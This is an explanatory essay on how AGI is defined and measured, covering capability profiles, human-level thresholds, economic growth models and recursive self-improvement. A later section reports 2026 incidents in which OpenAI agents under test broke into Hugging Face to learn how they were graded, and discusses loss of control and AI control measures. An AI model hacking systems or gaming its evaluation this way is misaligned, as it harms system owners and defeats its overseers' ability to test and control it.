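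Being above the median on all ten faculties is a stricter standard than being above it on any one. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would meet it (one half to the tenth power). The true share is larger, because people who are good at one kind of mental test tend to be good at others, but it must be well below half. A system that met this standard would be a better all-rounder than the typical person, even if it were only slightly above average at everything.

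DeepMind's switch from skilled adults to adults with at least an upper secondary education makes sense for attention or memory, because everyone uses them and there is no separate group of skilled adults. It works less well for specialist knowledge, which DeepMind's list includes under memory. A system that knows more medicine than 99 per cent of educated adults might still know less than the median doctor, and so fall below Competent under the 2023 rules.

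Each percentage would also be uncertain. Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of error:

- **Task quality.** Badly written prompts or too narrow a set of tasks can make the results uninformative.
- **Construct validity.** This is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A reasoning test has poor validity if a system can pass it by recalling the answers.
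- **Randomness.** The same AI system can give very different results when it repeats the same task, especially if the task has many steps.

A system's score for a faculty also depends on how it is calculated. Testers could simply combine the results from all the tasks for that faculty, or they could use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. The paper leaves the choice open. It illustrates the three profiles with hypothetical systems, and DeepMind does not appear to have published a full profile of a real one.

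In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators, which grade AI more coarsely. They comprise nine scales, including language, problem solving, creativity and social interaction, each with five levels and human-equivalent ability at the top. Experts assign the levels using their judgement rather than percentiles, and in the first edition they placed the leading AI systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. The OECD also included robotics and the handling of objects, which Hendrycks and DeepMind's 2023 levels exclude.

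### What the Kaggle competition produced

DeepMind ran its competition to build the missing tests with Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. According to the announcement by Burnell and colleagues, entrants competed for a share of $200,000 and had a month to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, the five areas with the largest gaps. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, says the new tests had to solve a problem with general benchmarks, which mix recall with reasoning and so make it hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or recognised an old one.

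One of the winning entries in executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple games that its co-designer describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku wrote that starting a farm had been a critical mistake, then kept building it. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which. Qwen3-30B found a winning match on its third turn but kept testing the alternatives until about turn 13, when the strengths reversed.

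These failures are easy to interpret because the games require little knowledge or arithmetic. The designer chose games with one clear winning strategy so that a wrong move would point to a particular weakness, such as an inability to drop a failing plan. But the human comparison group was five testers, who found the games quite trivial. Their results show that the games are easy for some people, but not what percentage of educated adults a model outperforms, which a DeepMind profile requires. A usable profile would require giving this test and many others to a representative sample.

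### Whether human tests are valid for machines

All these proposals face the objection that a test of an ability in people may measure something else in a machine. A test score is informative about a person because psychologists know a good deal about how people get such scores. Someone who hears five words and repeats them has to hold them in mind, because the sounds have gone. A language model given the same list as text still has it in its context window when it answers, so its task is closer to copying from a page. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full points for working memory in text, but it isn't obvious that the points mean what they would for a person.

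The Stroop task, part of the naming-speed test in Hendrycks's scheme, raises a similar difficulty. People are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue, because they can't help reading the word. To pass, a system must show a delay of less than 90 milliseconds. A program that only detected the colour of the pixels would show no delay because it had no reading habit to overcome, so its result would not be evidence that it was good at finding names.

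Hendrycks and colleagues respond partly by limiting what they infer from each test. Psychologists often treat Raven's matrices as a good guide to a person's general intelligence, but they use them only as a direct measure of induction, since the link with other abilities may not hold in AI. They recommend rewording questions or using similar new ones in case models have memorised the answers. They also treat most benchmark results as necessary but not sufficient, so a high mark on a public test doesn't prove that a system has the ability.

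These are sensible precautions, but they weaken the case for using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The evidence for the theory is that certain test results correlate in people. If they don't correlate in machines, there is no strong reason to expect a machine's abilities to fall into the same ten groups, and the theory becomes a well-researched checklist of things people can do. A checklist is still useful for finding gaps, but it gives less support to the claim that a system with 100 points has everything general intelligence requires. A later section covers the empirical question of whether AI test results share a common factor.

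Burnell and colleagues instead keep the 2023 principle of judging only what a system can do, and they expect that some parts of human cognition won't matter for machines. For instance, they note that the division between short-term and long-term memory describes human brains, so they ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. They would also test a whole system, including its built-in tools, while tools aren't allowed in many of Hendrycks's tests.

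The two approaches could give opposite results for the same product. Suppose a developer gives a model a file where it writes notes after each session and reads them before the next, so the system can tell a user what they discussed last week. DeepMind's approach would count this as memory if the notes were part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call it another contortion, because the model itself has learned nothing. Their position has some force if the notes stop working after a month of complicated work, but a long enough test would reveal that failure without assuming how memory should work. DeepMind's approach has its own difficulty, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. A system that searches the Internet for a historical date demonstrates search rather than memory. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make it a test of memory.

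A low score can also mislead. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the Turn Bench designer points out that a result depends on both the model's ability and how well the prompt brings it out, and wonders whether some models were making their best effort. The suggested remedy is to try many prompts and report the range. If a system fails a simple test under every prompt, that is fairly strong evidence that it lacks something most people have. Success is harder to interpret because a machine has more ways than a person to pass a test without having the ability being tested.

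The designer also doubts that good results in such games predict good work on real jobs. Decades of research connect people's test scores with their success at work, but there is little comparable research on language models. Burnell and colleagues agree that this research remains to be done, and say that developers must test a system on the actual job before deploying it. They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle in complex dealings with people. Researchers could check these predictions by measuring the profiles of several systems and then giving each the same month of office work.

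## The case for a single threshold at human level

A profile can show that a system reasons well and remembers badly, but an employer may only want to know whether it can do a job without a person. For this reason, Todd thinks a single line at human level is worth drawing, though he accepts that ability is continuous. An AI that can do only part of what people do remains a tool that makes its users more productive, as earlier tools did. If an AI could do nearly everything a person can, it could work independently, so running more copies would be more like adding people to the labour force than buying better software.

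A good tool might let a law firm's twenty lawyers handle twice as many cases, but after that the firm could grow only by hiring. If an AI could do a lawyer's whole job, the firm could take on as many cases as it had clients and computers for. Todd points out that electricity, computers and the internet left economic growth at a steady 2 per cent or so a year. He thinks AI past the human-level threshold could break that pattern, partly because it could do scientific research, including research on AI. A century of scientific progress might then take ten years, and people might lose control over their future.

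Like Morris and colleagues, Todd compares AI with people who are skilled at the task, but his argument requires a stricter standard than some of the definitions he cites. OpenAI's definition requires only "most" economically valuable work. A system that could do 60 per cent of that work would still need people for the other 40, so in many jobs it would be a tool. The change he describes comes when AI can do almost all the work.

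### Why the last few per cent matter

Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and an AI system can do a share *f* of it in almost no time. The rest still takes the person 100 × (1 − *f*) hours, so the job gets done 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast as before. Engineers use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer.

| Share of the job the AI does | Time left for the person | Speed of the whole job |
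|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 hours | 1× |
| 50% | 50 hours | 2× |
| 90% | 10 hours | 10× |
| 99% | 1 hour | 100× |
| 99.9% | 6 minutes | 1,000× |

The first 90 percentage points make the job ten times faster, and the next nine make it ten times faster again. As *f* approaches 1, the speed rises without limit. This calculation, which Todd doesn't give, explains how AI could improve smoothly for years with modest effects, then have enormous effects over the last few points.

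The calculation assumes that the AI's share takes no time. If the AI instead works twenty times as fast as the person, the job runs about 7 times faster at 90 per cent coverage, 17 times faster at 99 per cent and 20 times faster at full coverage. The gain is still large, but most of the sharp rise near full coverage disappears.

The effect also depends on how quickly *f*, the AI's share of the job, rises. If the AI takes over another ten percentage points of the job each year, starting from half, the speed-up goes from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and in the following year it has no limit. But the remaining work may be the hardest. If the AI takes over half of what is left each year, the speed-up doubles annually, from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, with no sudden jump in any year. The case for a sharp change near human level therefore holds only if the last steps of a job are not much harder to automate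 than the earlier ones.

### Economic models of full automation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They treat production as a long list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. In their main model the tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. For example, a restaurant with a robot that cooks every meal instantly can still serve only as many diners as its waiters can handle.

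When tasks are complementary, growth explodes only if machines can do all of them, because the shortage of labour holds growth back as long as some tasks need people. If machines do every task in the production of goods, the growth rate keeps rising as technology improves. If they do every task in research, and discoveries make further discoveries easier, output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time. A real economy can't produce infinite output, so this result is best read as growth accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

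In the same model, the economy can also approach full automation smoothly. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, as in the halving example. Growth settles at a steady rate. Workers still earn about two-thirds of national income despite having fewer and fewer tasks, because automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on what still requires labour. Aghion and colleagues also note that computers had become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War without any acceleration in economic growth, so enormous progress in one kind of task was evidently not enough to speed it up.

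The requirement that machines do every task depends on how easily tasks can substitute for one another. If they substitute somewhat more easily than in the main model, growth can explode once machines do a large enough share. (The published proof of this result contained a mistake, which the economist Phil Trammell found and corrected.) Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, state the condition as

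Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

where Γ is the automated share of research tasks, Φ is the automated share of production tasks, and θ measures how far existing knowledge helps or hinders new discoveries. If existing knowledge makes no difference, θ is 0 and the two shares only have to add up to more than 100 per cent. Half of research and 60 per cent of production would be enough. If ideas get harder to find, so that θ is −1, half of research would have to go with more than 75 per cent of production. Either way, the explosion would begin well before AI could do everything.

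Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can do all the tasks people can, but their model shows that wages may collapse before AGI arrives. Workers earn more than machines only while labour is scarcer in human tasks than capital is in automated ones. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. At that ratio, workers would lose their advantage once machines could do 4.6/5.6 of the tasks, or about 82 per cent. Investment in more machines raises that figure, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

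In a simulation where full automation takes twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. In another, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones, so AGI does not arrive. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up. A government that waited for AGI before helping workers could therefore be too late in both cases.

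These simulations illustrate possibilities and are not intended as forecasts. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to base their projections on American data going back to 1950. They estimated which tasks machines had taken over, and when, by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". If AI continues the historical pattern, they project that growth will reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, they project that growth will explode around 2060, but only when machines take over the last tasks that hold output back. The draft is preliminary, and its projections depend heavily on which part of the past is used as a guide.

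AI may become dangerous at yet another point. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the economic benefits, since an economy needs all its links to work, but could bring some of the risks forward, since an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

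### Automated AI research

The bottleneck arithmetic applies to a particular activity, not to intelligence in general. An AI could speed up AI research a hundredfold by doing 99 per cent of that work, even if it were very bad at selling houses or comforting patients. Another AI might do 99 per cent of all cognitive tasks and still leave a bottleneck in research, if the other 1 per cent included choosing which experiments to run. Jones similarly points out that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

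Todd recognises that AI may automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. He suggests a practical test of whether this has happened, which is whether stopping the use of AI would slow progress more than firing all the human researchers. The test identifies the point at which AI contributes more than the researchers do, which could come while they are still doing essential work. It does not require AI to match people on any fixed share of tasks.

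Automation on that scale might set up a feedback loop in which better AI finds better ways to build AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out what the loop would need to sustain itself. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computing power, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. Past discoveries also affect later ones directly, usually by using up the easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in a result when its cause rises by 1 per cent. They say that acceleration sustains itself if

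(effect of algorithms on further discovery) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on further discovery) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent, the loop adds 0.4. The total is 0.8, so each improvement leads to a proportionally smaller one, and progress slows unless researchers get more people or computing power. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, the loop would add 0.8 and the total would be 1.2. Progress would then speed up without more people or computing power.

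The available data suggest that AI had not reached this point by September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents were launched. Over ten points, research productivity would rise about 2.4-fold at the estimated rate, compared with fourfold at the required one.

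The paper emphasises that this comparison is rough. A modest error in either number could reverse the result, and the paper reports ample evidence that the benefit to research is growing. It also asks AI companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, along with their spending on researchers, data and computing. Without these figures, outsiders have to infer the strength of the loop from evidence about engineers, who do only part of the work.

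Full automation would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because improvements may become harder to find and researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. Aghion and colleagues compare searching for ideas to fishing, where a better fisherman does not add fish to the pond. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration also does not require full automation. It compares the strengths of the links while holding the number of human researchers constant, so people could still be doing part of the work when the acceleration began.

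*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a measure like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The measure compares how strongly AI's contribution feeds into the next generation of AI with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When it is above 1, small improvements build on one another across generations. This need not happen at any particular level of capability, and it can begin before anyone notices faster progress. Progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as heavy spending, while the measure is below 1. Two companies with identical models might presumably be on opposite sides of 1 if one had far more computing power for experiments.

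Even if AI research accelerates, the effects might not quickly reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that most paid work requires. AI could improve very quickly at narrow capabilities but slowly at broad ones. Todd gives two reasons for drawing the line at human level, extra labour and automated research, and these could then apply years apart.

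### The claim that AI is already past the threshold

Other writers also think a threshold matters but believe AI has already crossed it. Most of them set it lower than Todd does.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish narrow systems from general ones. A narrow system does only the tasks its engineers had in mind, even if there are many of them. The language models of 2023 could do a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. For example, a model could write a poem about cats in the style of Hemingway without having been trained on that task. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare these models to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from 1945 that was the first general-purpose electronic computer. They expect later generations to see the models as the first AGI, despite their many flaws.

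The comparison explains why generality might come before competence, but it is imperfect. A slow general-purpose computer can do any calculation that a fast one can, given enough time and memory, but a language model that loses track of a long project may not finish it even with more time. Its flaws may limit which tasks it can do as well as how quickly and reliably it does them.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also say that general intelligence needs a "multidimensional scorecard" and that better measurement shows it to be continuous. They cite research by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues on arithmetic with five-digit numbers. Small models get every answer wrong and large enough ones get most right, which looks like a sudden new ability. If researchers add easier problems and give partial credit for correct digits, the measured improvement is gradual.

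Even so, the jump matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be correct. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right or wrong independently. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 90 and then to 99 per cent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 to 59 and then to 95 per cent. The model's skill has improved smoothly, but an accountant who could not have used it before might now consider it. As with the bottleneck arithmetic, the change seems abrupt because every part has to work.

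A more recent version of the claim compares models directly with individual people. In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, says the four authors work in philosophy, linguistics and data science. They define general intelligence as strong performance across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. They do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike mind or superhuman abilities, since no person is perfect or can do everything.

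Chen and colleagues propose judging AI by three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, much as people judge one another's intelligence by a range of achievements. Basic literacy and adequate conversation satisfy the lowest tier. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models have reached the expert tier. Since hardly any people reach the top tier, they do not think AGI requires it.

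Chen and colleagues also answer some common objections by comparing models with people. To the objection that models confidently state falsehoods, they reply that people have false memories. They argue that lacking a body does not make a model less intelligent, just as Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They think the demand for perfect reliability or instant learning often comes from companies that care about profit, which is separate from the question of intelligence.

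Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of current AI methods, rejects this use of the evidence in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. He argues that a benchmark tests a specific ability under controlled conditions, so success on many benchmarks need not amount to general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly concede this, since developers may have tuned a model to the type of question in a law exam. Chen and colleagues can reply that it would be surprising if narrow preparation explained success in so many fields. But success across many exams is weak evidence about work unlike an exam, such as running a project for a month.

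Contributors to online forums have argued more simply that a definition of general intelligence must be wrong if most people would fail it, because people are the standard example of general intelligence. If AI must be able to do anything any human can do, it must be able to do what Einstein did. Such a definition also makes AGI seem far away and may distract people from how quickly AI is improving. Some of these contributors therefore want to use "AGI" for systems with ordinary human ability and "superintelligence" for those that equal or surpass the best people.

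This criticism is fair when a definition is labelled human-level but requires genius. It is weaker against a standard meant to predict AI's effects on the world. Critics on the same forums reply that much of what humanity achieves comes from people doing things most others can't, and that warnings about AGI were always about a system that could do those things. A hospital relies on surgeons, pharmacists and electricians, none of whom could do all three jobs, so an AI that could replace its whole staff would have to be more versatile than any of them.

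### Todd's reply

Todd was responding to X users who said that Claude Code and GPT-5.3 were already AGI, but most of his reply also applies to these arguments. He agreed that AI was impressively general and superhuman at some tasks, but denied that it was AGI under the most prominent definitions, because it was still worse than almost everyone at other tasks. His examples were running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it, learning from experience over more than about a week, and completing projects that last more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He was writing when GPT-5.4 was current, so newer models may have closed some of these gaps.

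The comparison with individual people does not remove this difficulty. A person can be generally intelligent without being able to do calculus or speak Portuguese. But almost every adult can remember last month's mistakes and see a household project through to the end, so a system that can't do these things lacks ordinary human abilities. A person with severe amnesia is still intelligent, as Chen and colleagues could reply, but few employers would expect that person to manage a long project alone, and Todd's threshold depends on whether a system could do such work.

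Todd also considers the claim that models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the right harness, which he calls "scaffolding". He thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills. Even if better software could fill them all, AGI would not exist until someone built that software. This argument is persuasive about what a product can do today but less informative about how soon the gaps will close, since new software may take months to write and a missing ability may take years of research.

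His last objection is that if people hear AGI has arrived and notice that life is much the same, they may conclude it was never a big deal and stop preparing for more capable systems. The forum contributors worry instead that people will keep saying "not yet" until it is too late. Both predictions are plausible, but neither side offers evidence of how the public reacts. The public's reaction also can't show whether a system meets the definition of AGI.

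Todd would prefer people to name the activity that AI can automate. His examples are coding, AI research, most remote work, scientific research, producing its own chips and power, and most economically important tasks, including physical ones. He expects each to have its own consequences, such as faster progress in AI or large revenues to pay for more research. This fits the bottleneck argument better than a single threshold at human level does, because AI could do all of one activity while still needing people for another.

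## The case against treating AGI as a milestone

Todd wants a threshold at human level because he expects AI beyond it to change the economy in ways that weaker AI could not. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Kapoor deny that any level of ability would have such an effect. In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, they summarize *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) as the claim that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts".

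Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay after OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use software tools while it reasoned. Some commentators were calling it AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a more reliable version of o3 might satisfy some definitions. It would even be superhuman at chess, since it could download and run a chess program. But they expected it to fail at many real jobs.

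### The comparison with a nuclear test

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI will be less obvious and less sudden in its effects than the atomic bomb, though they believe many people expect otherwise. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded. The weapon soon helped to end the Second World War and changed relations between states. Because AGI would lack such clear signs, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a government that funded a "Manhattan Project for AGI" could not tell when it had reached the goal or how much more to spend.

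Andrew Conner, in correspondence that Milan posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines people in the nineteenth century waiting for an "artificial general machine". Machines now dig holes and bend metal far better than people, dishwashers are about as good as a person but save time, and people still make most clothes because sewing is hard for machines. Conner therefore thinks it is meaningless to ask when machines overtook people at mechanical tasks. But he thinks AI that was better than nearly everyone at nearly everything would be a huge change worth planning for, even if nobody noticed the day it arrived.

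Conner's example shows that AGI could matter without being a milestone, which is compatible with most of the essay. An announcement of AGI would still give a factory owner little to act on, much as she could not have chosen which machine to buy from news that machines had overtaken people "in general". An announcement can matter if people agree in advance that it will, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in a contract clause they have since ended. The larger disagreement is about how quickly the effects would follow.

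### How slowly technologies spread

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the longer Knight First Amendment Institute paper behind the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and deciding to use those products. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that can read doctors' referral letters. A software company must then turn it into a booking system, and a hospital must buy the system. Other hospitals may follow once they have retrained their clerks and decided who is responsible for a missed referral. A better model speeds up the first step but may not make the later ones much faster.

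Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3 per cent, and the period was remarkable for how long that growth lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move to new tasks as automation makes the old ones cheap. The "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition of AGI would therefore change while AI was taking it over.

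They apply the same reasoning to the rivalry between the United States and China. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind in AI models, and they expected knowledge of how to build models to keep leaking across borders. If the economic effects take decades, a lead of a few months is worth little. The advantage would go to the country whose firms and public services made better use of AI, regardless of which country built AGI first.

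Some evidence supports them. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly uses figures from Altman to show how far use can lag behind ability. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, 7 per cent of ChatGPT's paying users and fewer than 1 per cent of its free users used reasoning models on a given day. These figures are old, and they partly reflect that users had to choose a model themselves, which the software could do for them. Programming is a harder test of the argument because programmers took up AI early. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, but that these companies still need engineers. The companies release software moderately faster, but he finds it unclear whether users are better off. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes a similar judgement from the AI researcher François Chollet, that AI could not do any job that existed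 in 2022 from start to finish without supervision.

Critics reply that slow effects do not make AI an ordinary technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may transform society as much as electricity did, but call it "normal" because they expect people to adapt to it and control it as they did with earlier inventions. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that AI's effects could start gradually and still be unlike anything before them. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, points out that people turned to mental work when machines replaced muscle, and asks what they would turn to if machines replaced brains too. AI may also speed up its own diffusion, which electricity could not do. For example, it could write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, though it could not settle who is to blame for a missed referral.

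AI revenue may be a better guide than history. Todd argues that extending the revenue trend is enough to suggest that AI will be capable of a wide range of jobs by 2030. But revenue and diffusion can grow at very different rates. If a few thousand software companies each spent ten times as much on AI, revenue would rise sharply even if most employers changed nothing. Fast revenue growth does show that some customers find AI very valuable, which would be hard to explain if it had few practical uses.

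### Self-improvement as a possible exception

AI companies do not have to wait for diffusion, since their researchers can use a new model as soon as it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2025 that this might set up a feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement, which could bring some abrupt changes. They doubted that it would, because progress might stall for lack of computing power or real-world data, or because researchers kept following the same popular ideas. They still wanted early warning of self-improvement, but argued that a definition of AGI would not provide it, since AGI could arrive long before or long after self-improvement took hold.

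Narayanan has since emphasized this exception more. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He added that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In his September note, he predicted that AI could do every task in most cognitive jobs without causing a discontinuity, because people would still handle what nobody can specify as a task. He made an exception for a closed loop in which AI develops AI without people. He thinks humans could lose control at that point, and that governments should regulate the loop rather than limit computing power or superintelligence.

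The best outside evidence on how close companies are to that loop comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People remained in control of the process.

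The same assessment supports Narayanan's warning that faster work on tasks does not mean equally fast progress. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's measured progress only doubled. The estimates came from informal polls and interviews, so they may be too high, but the bottleneck arithmetic would also predict such a gap. However, METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

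*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes using AI as an important input to AI research, which has a long history, from letting AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight. Anthropic was doing the former in October 2026. Narayanan's concern, and the essay's, is the latter. If they are right, the milestone is giving AI that control rather than reaching AGI.

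### Capability, power and the incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that people will lose control of AI once it passes some level of ability. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the environment. A model that drafts emails for a clerk has little power, but it has much more if the clerk's employer lets it send the emails, sign contracts and pay suppliers. They say that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mixes the two when he describes "powerful AI" in terms of both abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and permissions, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because people grant the permissions, they can keep even a very capable system as a tool. They expect business incentives, with regulation where necessary, to discourage companies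 from using AI without proper oversight.

In 2026, however, AI agents acted in ways that nobody had authorised. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the Internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed jaggedness, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve at skills such as hacking.

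They maintain that the rest of their view has held up. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that the misbehaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding it. But they no longer assume that companies will get control right. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in control so that it keeps pace with more capable agents.

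Other evidence is mixed. In *AI #188*, thezvi reports that OpenAI withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment failures, so a company can still decide not to release a system. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose writers claim no special knowledge of AI, finds little sign that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. That somewhat eases the worry about machines with their own purposes, but agents that break into computers still harm the owners.

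The incidents weaken the claim that an agent's power depends only on what people allow. A more capable agent can find more ways around a restriction, so people have to work harder to keep its power within the limits they chose. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face only had to be good at hacking, not match people at most cognitive work. The incidents are therefore better evidence for monitoring particular abilities than for waiting for AGI.

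### Three ways of defining AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor think the search for a better definition will fail, because people care about AGI for its effects but have to define it by properties of the system. They group existing definitions by whether each refers to a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests.

OpenAI's 2018 definition is their example of a definition by impact. They agree that AI that outperformed everyone at most valuable work would certainly matter. But whether it can do so depends on both the system's abilities and what people let it do. Society will not let AI run large medical experiments on people as it sees fit, so AI can't fully replace a medical researcher, however able it is. Laboratory tests also can't reproduce the conditions of a real workplace well enough to settle the question in advance. The evidence would come only after AI had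 spread widely, too late for the definition to serve as a warning.

This seems too pessimistic. Doctors learn a lot about a drug from a trial with a few thousand patients, long before millions take it. An insurer could similarly let an AI system run one claims office for a year, with people ready to step in, and compare the results with its other offices. This test would not show what happens in every job, but it would give more warning than waiting for the whole economy to change.

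Some definitions of AGI depend on how a system works internally, and require it to reason, learn and understand causes as people do. Researchers can't easily observe this, and systems have passed tests such as Turing's without the humanlike qualities the tests were supposed to reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform society long before it resembles a person in every respect.

Most definitions rely on behaviour, usually benchmark scores. For example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines parity between people and machines by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. But developers can train a system to do well on a benchmark without making it useful. Private and changing tests reduce this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating a test score as proof that AI has reached a point where its effects on the world will change. They do not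 dismiss testing, and their own team has introduced CRUX, which evaluates AI on long, messy tasks.

### The argument that people are not general either

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, object to the "general" in AGI. They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as moving about and understanding what they see, and that people feel general because they rarely notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programs that are not especially hard to write play far better, so on this view he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

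Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both claims may be true, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could do without those limits.

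They also argue that specialised AI is more practical, because a system with limited energy and computing power will do better if those resources go to a few tasks rather than an unlimited number. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem, and AlphaFold, which advanced the prediction of protein structures by specialising in it. Different tasks can also interfere with one another when a single model learns them all. They would therefore use separate AI systems for predicting protein structures and folding laundry.

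The theorem is less damaging to AGI than it sounds, because it covers every possible problem, including those with no pattern to learn. The tasks that people care about have much in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several related tasks together can help. They also note that some large models send each query to specialised parts of themselves. A developer could therefore build specialists and still sell a single system that translates, writes code and does mathematics. A customer who wants to replace an office worker would care more about that range than about how the model achieves it.

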